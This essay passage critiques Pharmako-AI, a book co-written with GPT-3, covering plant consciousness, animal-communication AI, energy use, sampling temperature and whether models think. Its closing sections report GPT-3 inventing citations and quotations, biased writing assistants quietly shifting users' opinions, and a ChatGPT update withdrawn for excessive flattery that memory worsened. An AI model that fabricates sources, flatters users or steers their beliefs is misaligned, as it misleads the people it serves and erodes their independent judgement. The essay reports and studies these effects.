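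Polanyi is a real Nobel laureate in chemistry, but he made his career at the University of Toronto. The Global Apollo Programme was also real. *A Global Apollo Programme to Combat Climate Change* (King, Browne and colleagues, 2015) proposed it five years before GPT-3 generated the passage. The London School of Economics produced the report, and Polanyi was not among its seven authors. The lead author, David King, is also a chemist, which may be part of why GPT-3 named another chemist, though this is a guess.

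The most serious error concerns the programme's purpose. King and colleagues gave it "one aim only", to make renewable energy cheaper than fossil fuels. They wanted new renewable power to undercut new coal in sunny countries by 2020 and worldwide from 2025. Governments that joined would spend 0.02% of GDP a year on research, mainly into solar power, electricity storage and smarter grids. The report treats the causes of climate change as known and contains no plan for a new science of living things.

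In an interview with Zuin in *K Allado-McDowell*, Allado-McDowell said that the model often attributes fictitious quotations to real people, and that these tend to sound like something the person might say. Cojocaru, in the same collection, complains that GPT-3 seems to get the general area right but fails with particulars. The Apollo passage is a good example, because the programme's name is almost right and nearly everything else is wrong.

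The argument about species doesn't depend on this paper, so the error doesn't refute it, but it does remove the argument's only scientific support. GPT-3's next sentence is an offer to describe "a new structure for human awareness that might underlie such an effort", but the real effort didn't require people to think differently about nature. King and colleagues thought that "one thing would be enough" to make energy clean: making clean energy cheaper than coal, gas or oil. The garbled citation therefore presents a competing answer to the climate crisis as support for the book's own.

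The rival answer also has limits, since cheap solar panels would not have stopped the sealers and won't stop anyone from clearing a forest for farmland. A defender of the chapter could have argued that preventing extinction, unlike cutting carbon emissions, requires people to value other species differently. That argument would serve the text better than an imaginary paper from Oxford.

### From artificial intelligence to animals and plants

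In the conversation with Davis that DoubleBlind published, Allado-McDowell says that one of the nobler goals of AI would be to "decenter us". People take their skill with language as proof that they are special, and a machine that writes coherent sentences unsettles this belief. They become curious about nonhuman intelligence, and Allado-McDowell can then point out that it has always surrounded them, in animals and plants.

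The last step is the least certain, because someone humbled by a chatbot may simply come to revere the chatbot. Davis remarks in the same conversation that people seem very willing to enchant machines. Allado-McDowell's evidence is that audiences at their talks ask about nonhuman intelligence, but these people chose to hear an artist discuss AI and ecology. *On Neural Media* presents the outcome as a choice between an endless TikTok and a better understanding of nature. Allado-McDowell also says that replacing the world's other forms of intelligence with AI would be "vastly insufficient", since a machine can't reproduce the senses of a bird or a spider.

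Bruce Clarke, a literary scholar who has written a book about Gaia theory, thinks GPT-3 itself sided with nature. In his essay for Gaian Systems, he admits that he expected a computer to dwell on the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours, and was pleasantly surprised that it would "take a stand for Gaia and living systems". Clarke accepts that Allado-McDowell prompted GPT-3 in this direction, but notes that the prompt did not include the word "Gaia" and that GPT-3 wrote much more about living things than the prompt contained.

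Both observations are correct, but they don't show that GPT-3 was taking a stand. A lament for lost species on the Californian coast makes "Gaia" a likely word, and a model like GPT-3 would continue a manifesto for the Singularity just as readily. Clarke is more convincing when he calls GPT-3's text "infra-human", meaning that it comes from within the human archive. On that view, the concern for nature that surprised him came from a great many human writers. Allado-McDowell has had similar doubts. They told The Wire Science that GPT-3 was "adamant" that people, plants, animals and even minerals express one linguistic process, and then asked, "Or was that my idea?"

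### Whether plants have a consciousness

In The Atlantic, Wilk quotes GPT-3 on plants: "They are not mindless objects. They have a consciousness." The text then describes this consciousness as a different kind from ours, which we can learn to understand.

Some biologists and philosophers take this possibility seriously. Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported in 2014 that potted mimosas stopped folding their leaves when repeatedly dropped a short distance, and still did not fold them when dropped about a month later. The philosopher Paco Calvo argues that plants, like animals, send electrical signals and adjust flexibly to their surroundings, and that requiring neurons for intelligence would exclude plants before anyone had examined the evidence.

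Lincoln Taiz and colleagues replied in *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019) that consciousness in animals depends on brains of some complexity, and that plants have nothing comparable. They think simpler mechanisms can explain plant behaviour. In 2016 Gagliano's group reported one of the most striking results on the other side, that pea seedlings had learned to associate the breeze from a fan with light, but Kasey Markel could not reproduce the effect in a larger experiment in 2020.

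There is good evidence that plants sense and respond to a great deal, and the mimosas may have a simple kind of memory. None of this establishes that being a plant feels like anything, so GPT-3's unqualified claim goes well beyond the evidence. The claim adds no new evidence, because GPT-3 learned about plants from what people had written.

### AI as a translator

Wilk says GPT-3's lines about plants reminded her of experiments in the 1960s in which researchers spent years trying to teach dolphins to speak English through their blowholes, hoping to prove that dolphins were intelligent. The dolphins tried hard and failed. Wilk thinks the effort was backward because dolphins already had an elaborate language of their own. She concludes that we should stop judging machines by how well they imitate us.

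Many biologists would hesitate to call dolphin communication a language, but Wilk is right about the experimenters' mistake. The example is awkward for *Pharmako-AI*, however, because people trained GPT-3 to produce human language, and it succeeded where the dolphins failed. Looking to its English for a nonhuman view of plants comes close to repeating the experimenters' mistake.

Allado-McDowell's proposal avoids the problem by training AI on data from the animals themselves. Allado-McDowell told Zuin that AI can find patterns in any data set and should help us understand our "non-human relations on Earth". In the Long Now talk, they cite Project CETI, which records sperm whales and analyzes the recordings with machine learning.

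Researchers have made progress since 2020, mostly in finding structure in animal calls. Sperm whales exchange codas, which are short patterned bursts of clicks. Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues, working with Project CETI, analysed 8,719 codas in 2024 and found that the whales combine rhythm, tempo and other features into a much larger repertoire than biologists had recognised. In 2025 Gašper Beguš and colleagues reported that the clicks also vary in ways that resemble human vowels. Neither team determined what a coda means. The Earth Species Project's NatureLM-audio, also from 2025, can answer typed questions about animal recordings, such as which species is calling, but it does not translate the calls.

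Google's DolphinGemma, announced in April 2025, is the closest counterpart to GPT-3 in animal communication research. It was trained on the Wild Dolphin Project's recordings of Atlantic spotted dolphins, which began in 1985. Given a series of dolphin sounds, it predicts which are likely to come next. This can help researchers find recurring patterns, but it doesn't translate the sounds. Readers could understand GPT-3's output because they already knew English, whereas nobody knows in advance what the whistles mean, so researchers still have to match the sounds to what the dolphins were doing.

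AI can draw people's attention to other species without translating their communication. Allado-McDowell also mentions the Society for the Protection of Underground Networks, which maps fungi around the world, and NASA's models of satellite images. A map of where fungi grow can help people protect them, whether or not fungi communicate.

### The energy that AI uses

In the chapter "AI Ethics", GPT-3's text calls the bond between life and machines "a symbiotic relationship". Biologists also count parasites as symbionts, so a symbiotic relationship may or may not benefit life. In the piece reprinted in *K Allado-McDowell*, Zeiba recalls that the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google over a paper on the risks of large language models, including harm to the environment.

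The scale of AI computing has grown greatly since the book came out. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch AI's "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026", from September 2026, lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating site, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. At full load, that equipment would use as much electricity as GPT-3's training in under an hour and a half, and would need nearly the whole output of what King and colleagues describe as a typical large power station.

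Allado-McDowell acknowledges the problem in the Long Now talk, saying that companies are setting aside their sustainability goals because of AI's energy needs and that society has to decide which uses deserve the computing power. They regard this as a matter of policy and coordination, and add that they can't stop the technology themselves. That is a reasonable position for one artist, but they don't say which uses society should give up or who should decide.

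The book's defenders can point out that two weeks of generating text used very little electricity compared with training the model, and that OpenAI would have trained GPT-3 anyway. They can add that the damage depends partly on where the electricity comes from, which is the problem the real Apollo programme set out to solve. Their best argument may be that ecological AI can be small. DolphinGemma has about 400 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while GPT-3 has 175 billion. Google designed DolphinGemma to run on the phones that dolphin researchers carry in the field, but if a phone is enough for this work, the work can't be used to justify Colossus 2.

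## Language, mind and whether a model can be a partner in thought

According to Clarke's essay for Gaian Systems, Allado-McDowell called GPT-3 a "thought-partner" at the American launch of *Pharmako-AI*. Whether that description is accurate depends partly on what language is and how much of thinking consists of language.

### Language in plants, matter and machines

One theme of the book, Allado-McDowell told The Wire Science, is that linguistic processes occur throughout nature and matter, "perhaps even at molecular and cosmic scales". They also called language fractal, meaning similar patterns recur at different scales, and self-referential, because words refer to other words. GPT-3 generated a grander version, which Davis quotes in Burning Shore: "Language is a fractal expression of life".

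The scientific support for this comes from biosemiotics, which treats even very simple organisms as interpreting signs. A bacterium swims towards a higher concentration of sugar, so the sugar works as a sign of food. "Sign" is a reasonable word because the bacterium can get it wrong, as when it swims towards a chemical that resembles food but that it can't digest.

Most biosemioticians attribute signs only to living things. A stone that wears away in the rain isn't mistaken about anything, and it is hard to see what we learn by calling its erosion a language. The view that signs extend beyond life has a precedent in the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought the universe was "perfused with signs". But even if Peirce was right, signs alone are not a language, because a bacterium cannot combine its signs into a question or a lie. By 2023 Allado-McDowell was more careful about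 this distinction, and said in the DoubleBlind conversation that semiotics "may be a separate thing from language".

The idea that words refer to other words fits GPT-3 better than it fits people. A child learns "hot" partly by touching something hot, but GPT-3 learned only from text. OpenAI's researchers wrote that large models of this kind "are not grounded in other domains of experience", a passage that Beatrice Bottomley quotes in *K Allado-McDowell*. A theory of language that someone develops while talking to a language model may therefore describe the model better than it describes human language.

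### The hand axe and the wordless self

The hand axe is the book's main example of a tool that reshaped thought. Wilk reports in The Atlantic that Allado-McDowell thinks skills such as axe-making probably helped early humans acquire language. Cojocaru, writing for the Institute of Network Cultures, connects the idea to the archaeologist Dietrich Stout, whose team found in 2015 that people's success in making stone tools was related both to their ability to judge what to do next and to activity in the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning.

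This shows that making a hand axe is mentally demanding for people today, but not that axes gave our ancestors language, since the same planning abilities could have come first and made both possible. Any such effect would also have worked through natural selection over a vast number of generations, whereas one writer worked with GPT-3 for two weeks. Learning to read would have been a closer comparison, because it changes a brain within a lifetime.

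If tools can change our thinking this much, a tool that produces language may seem to threaten the self. Allado-McDowell told Davis that people who see a machine using language as they do wonder, "then what am I?" Allado-McDowell's own answer draws on meditation, which they say can lead to states of mind with less language, where awareness continues. GPT-3 supplied a name for something similar, "Quiet Beat Thinking", defined in its text as "the awareness of the space between thoughts". Chan suspects in Bookforum that it learned to coin such phrases from New Age books.

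Leif Weatherby, a literary scholar, makes a related point when he writes that language "is not thought or meaning as such", and adds that he can convey this only in language (quoted in Kirschenbaum 2025, *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*). Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues offered better evidence than introspection in 2024, when they pointed out that some people who have lost most of their language to brain damage can still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about causes. So Allado-McDowell is probably right that a person is more than their words. But the same evidence also counts against GPT-3 as a partner in thought, because if thinking does not depend on language, a model may be able to produce language without thinking.

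### From consciousness to symbiosis in "AI Ethics"

The chapter "AI Ethics" sets machine consciousness aside. Davis attributes to Allado-McDowell a passage arguing that, to think beyond the human, we must look for a "seeking for the unseen of language" at every level of communication, including AI's new capacity to make meaning. The text continues, "The question is not about the emergence of consciousness in artificial intelligence." It then describes meaning as "the result of experience, at all levels of being". Clarke treats these later lines as GPT-3's.

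The difficulty is the word "experience". If it means feeling something, the text has attributed consciousness to everything rather than setting it aside. If it means only being affected by something, then a pebble has experience and therefore meaning, and the claim that AI makes meaning is no longer interesting.

GPT-3's text then moves to symbiosis. In it, machines are "co-creating life in its own image", they "cannot live without us", and "In this view, machines can never lose." Machines do depend on people to build and power data centres. But an ethics in which machines and life both always win gives us no way to tell a good use of AI from a bad one. GPT-3's text in an earlier chapter is better on this point, warning that people who use these tools only for "productivity hacks" or to accumulate capital "are doing it wrong".

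Zuin thought the last pages came close to founding a religion. Allado-McDowell replied, in the interview included in *K Allado-McDowell*, that people can have religious experiences with little or no technology. They said that "technofetishistic proposals about spirituality" are, at worst, a way for capital to capture something that belongs to every being. This ethical claim is more useful than any in the passages about winning.

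### The oracle and its temperature

By the end of the two weeks, GPT-3 seemed to Allado-McDowell more like a system of divination than a writing tool. A tarot reader shuffles a deck, draws a card and interprets it in light of a question. Someone consulting the I Ching, an ancient Chinese divination book, tosses coins or counts yarrow stalks to select one of its 64 figures, then reads the accompanying text. In the chapter "Mercurial Oracle", GPT-3's text defines an oracle as "an autological (self-referential) semiotic (information) system".

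The part of GPT-3 that resembles shuffling is the partly random choice of each word, which the temperature setting controls.

If the text so far is "The plant began to", the model might give "grow" a probability of 60%, "flower" 30% and "speak" 10%. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing 0.36 by the total of 0.46 gives "grow" a new probability of 78%.

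| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grow | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| flower | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| speak | 2% | 10% | 19% |

The talking plant is about nine times as likely at the highest of these temperatures as at the lowest. One unlikely word like this can change everything that follows. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

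This is why Allado-McDowell told Chan that the randomness is the oracular part. As with a card, the person has to make sense of something they didn't choose.

That explanation understates the model's contribution. A tarot deck contains the same 78 cards whatever the question is, while GPT-3 computes its probabilities from the question itself, so asking about plant consciousness makes answers about plant consciousness more likely. The replies will seem much more apt than a random card, and a person may mistake that aptness for insight. Allado-McDowell could also discard a response and generate another. A tarot reader who kept drawing until a card felt right would learn mainly about their own preferences, but that might have been useful to Allado-McDowell, who wanted to see the hidden parts of their own thinking.

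Allado-McDowell told Davis that whether tarot is "ontologically real" is beside the point, since tarot shapes how people understand their lives. This works as a defence of using tarot for self-reflection, but it doesn't help when the oracle's answer is a claim about the world, such as that plants are conscious.

Allado-McDowell compares language models to Hermes, the Greek god of translators and interpreters, and writes that "the correspondence is clear", listing trade, music and divination among the models' likely uses. In GPT-3's more cautious text, such a system "does not have to be a language deity".

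Bottomley, who discusses the passage, would hesitate to compare GPT-3 to a god. If she had to, she would choose a Greek one, because Greek gods have human whims and biases. She adds that both the gods and GPT-3 depend on the human world without taking part in it as humans do. Her version is better because it implies that GPT-3's output, like a Greek god's word, should not be taken on trust. Critics of how AI companies collect their training data would also find Hermes a fitting comparison, since he was the god of thieves.

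### The case for a partner

The best evidence for partnership is that GPT-3 gave Allado-McDowell ideas to work with. It drew out what they had left unstated and coined words, including "meglanguage", for a kind of communication through images. Allado-McDowell told Zuin they couldn't tell whether the word referred to a technology or to a latent psychic ability, and liked the ambiguity. They see a model's glitches as places "where new thoughts can be co-created".

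Allado-McDowell also told The Wire Science that the exchange at one point felt too dry, "like an over-caffeinated brainstorm". They typed that they missed the gratitude they knew from contemplative practice, and they said the output then became profound, as if GPT-3 had been waiting for them to speak from the heart. More likely, the warmer prompt made a warmer continuation more probable. Clarke concludes that it was the human's heart that was opening.

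Wilk argues that neither a human nor an AI could have written the book alone, and that this is clearest where the form suddenly changes as they respond to each other. She is right, but this does little to show that GPT-3 was a partner in thought, since nobody could produce a tarot reading without a deck either. Wilk broadens collaboration to include the gut bacteria that affect our moods. GPT-3 certainly qualifies in that sense, but so do things that can't think. A partner in thought should also be able to improve an idea in response to an objection.

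### The case against

Allado-McDowell raised the simplest objection: "Am I just talking to myself?" They had written the prompts, chosen the replies and carried the themes from day to day. The best answer is Clarke's point that GPT-3's text comes from the human archive, which makes it more "numerously human than humans taken one by one". On this view, Allado-McDowell was responding to other people's words, though their own prompts and pruning determined which words they encountered.

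Clarke also borrows an argument from the sociologist Elena Esposito, who writes that communicating with an algorithm that doesn't understand the content "works not despite, but because of this". The program needs only the patterns in what people have written, and the meaning arises when someone reads the result. This makes GPT-3 a partner in communication but not in thought. Allado-McDowell seems to agree, since they told Chan that the model knows every reference but has "no actual understanding" beyond written descriptions. Chan defends GPT-3 by arguing that a sentence people are likely to say must mean something to someone, which is true but also applies to clichés.

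Cojocaru objects that "co-creation does not mean 'co-thinking'." She found that contemporary philosophy contains GPT-3's ideas in slightly better form, and judged that language models write at the level of non-experts. She took psilocybin while working on her essay. After what was probably an increased dose, GPT-3's text "started to signal more strongly" and she summarised a chapter by drawing it. Several readers have told Allado-McDowell that they understood the book only on mushrooms. If a passage makes sense only to a reader on psychedelics, the reader is probably supplying most of the meaning.

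The prompts given to GPT-3 were often very general, and people rarely give precise answers to vague questions about language and the cosmos either. Cojocaru also reports breakthroughs while writing with InferKit, a free text generator, and looked forward to sharing "the burden of authorship", and a program doesn't have to be an expert to help in these ways.

Marraccini objects to both the prose and the use of writers' labour. She calls GPT-3 "ossified labor", built from text that companies took from other writers, and complains that those writers are absent from Allado-McDowell's books. Allado-McDowell could reply that they labelled the machine's words openly and that every author learns from other people's books, but labelling the words doesn't pay the writers, and a human reader doesn't become a commercial product. The issue remains unsettled. In a case about a different company's models,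 a US judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion.

Marraccini quotes a passage in which GPT-3 wrote two paragraphs about freedom and post-cyberpunk, and Allado-McDowell then wrote, "With what name can we call forth a new Singularity?" She finds the writing so "tiresomely pseudo-philosophical" that readers may stop caring who wrote it. Allado-McDowell's paragraph is no clearer than GPT-3's. Chan is kinder, finding GPT-3 trite or obscure in some places and beautiful in others. Allado-McDowell has since conceded that readers gave the book "a certain generosity" because it was new, and that they became more critical of what the model produced.

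### Whether a model only remixes

In "Hyperspatial Art", Allado-McDowell and GPT-3 ask whether art has an "outside". If everything is a reshuffling of existing patterns, a neural network can be an artist by performing "a convincing, but not truly novel remixing of patterns". But artists must be "portals to an outside" if art requires something truly new.

In 2021 many critics were sure that models only remixed existing text. Cojocaru quotes the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". By November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was using "stochastic parrots" as a joke. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised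 form of the hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean.

An earlier result is better evidence about whether a model can produce new ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are extremely hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She said the paper reads like the work of someone "on psychedelics", with citations that are often irrelevant, a style that readers of *Pharmako-AI* will recognise. But she also said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a new way of encoding information, and uses neither of the codes she would have expected.

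Remixing existing ideas can also produce a discovery, and the idea of a portal isn't needed to explain it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new", because its tools already existed. Quanta Magazine (2026) nevertheless calls the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

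None of this makes GPT-3 a better thinker in retrospect. "Meglanguage" was new too, but nothing can check it the way a proof checker checks a proof. Current models also do worse where quality is harder to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. A writer working with them would still have to prune their output.

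Aaronson had already described something closer to a partner in thought in *The QMA Singularity* (2025). When GPT-5 gave him a wrong answer to a problem in quantum computing, he explained how he knew it was wrong, and it tried again. Within half an hour it suggested a function that worked, and he and his co-author could check it themselves. He compared the exchange to working with a graduate student or colleague, but allowed that the idea might have been in the training data. He and GPT-5 had a humbler kind of "outside", a mathematical fact that neither could change by arguing. Allado-McDowell was looking for outputs that resonated with their own ideas and had no such check.

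### What co-writing does to the writer

Experiments have since confirmed that writing with a model can change what people think. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant based on GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue for that side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had shifted the same way.

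Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, covering issues such as the death penalty. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them didn't prevent the effect. Reading similar arguments as ordinary text had less influence, so writing with the suggestions seems to add to the effect.

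In a 2025 study of 118 people from India and the United States, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions made the Indian participants write more like Americans. When people wrote about a favourite food or holiday, the assistant tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. This is a measurable form of Cojocaru's complaint about generality, because the model steers accounts of a particular experience towards a more common one.

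These experiments were all short, so they can't confirm Stiegler's warning that people might eventually lose the ability to think. But they do lend credibility to Allado-McDowell's sense that GPT-3 was influencing their beliefs. Unlike most of Williams-Ceci's participants, Allado-McDowell suspected the influence.

Someone repeating the project today would probably use a chatbot, whereas GPT-3 just continued a text. Companies train today's chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot too flattering. Many chatbots can also remember earlier conversations, so a writer's favourite images could return without the writer dreaming of them first. OpenAI said memory had made the flattery worse in some cases.

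An assistant that remembers a writer's beliefs and tends to agree with them would make Allado-McDowell's question of whether they were talking to themself much harder to answer. But a writer can also ask the assistant to find the weakest point in their argument, and today's models are far better at this than GPT-3 was.
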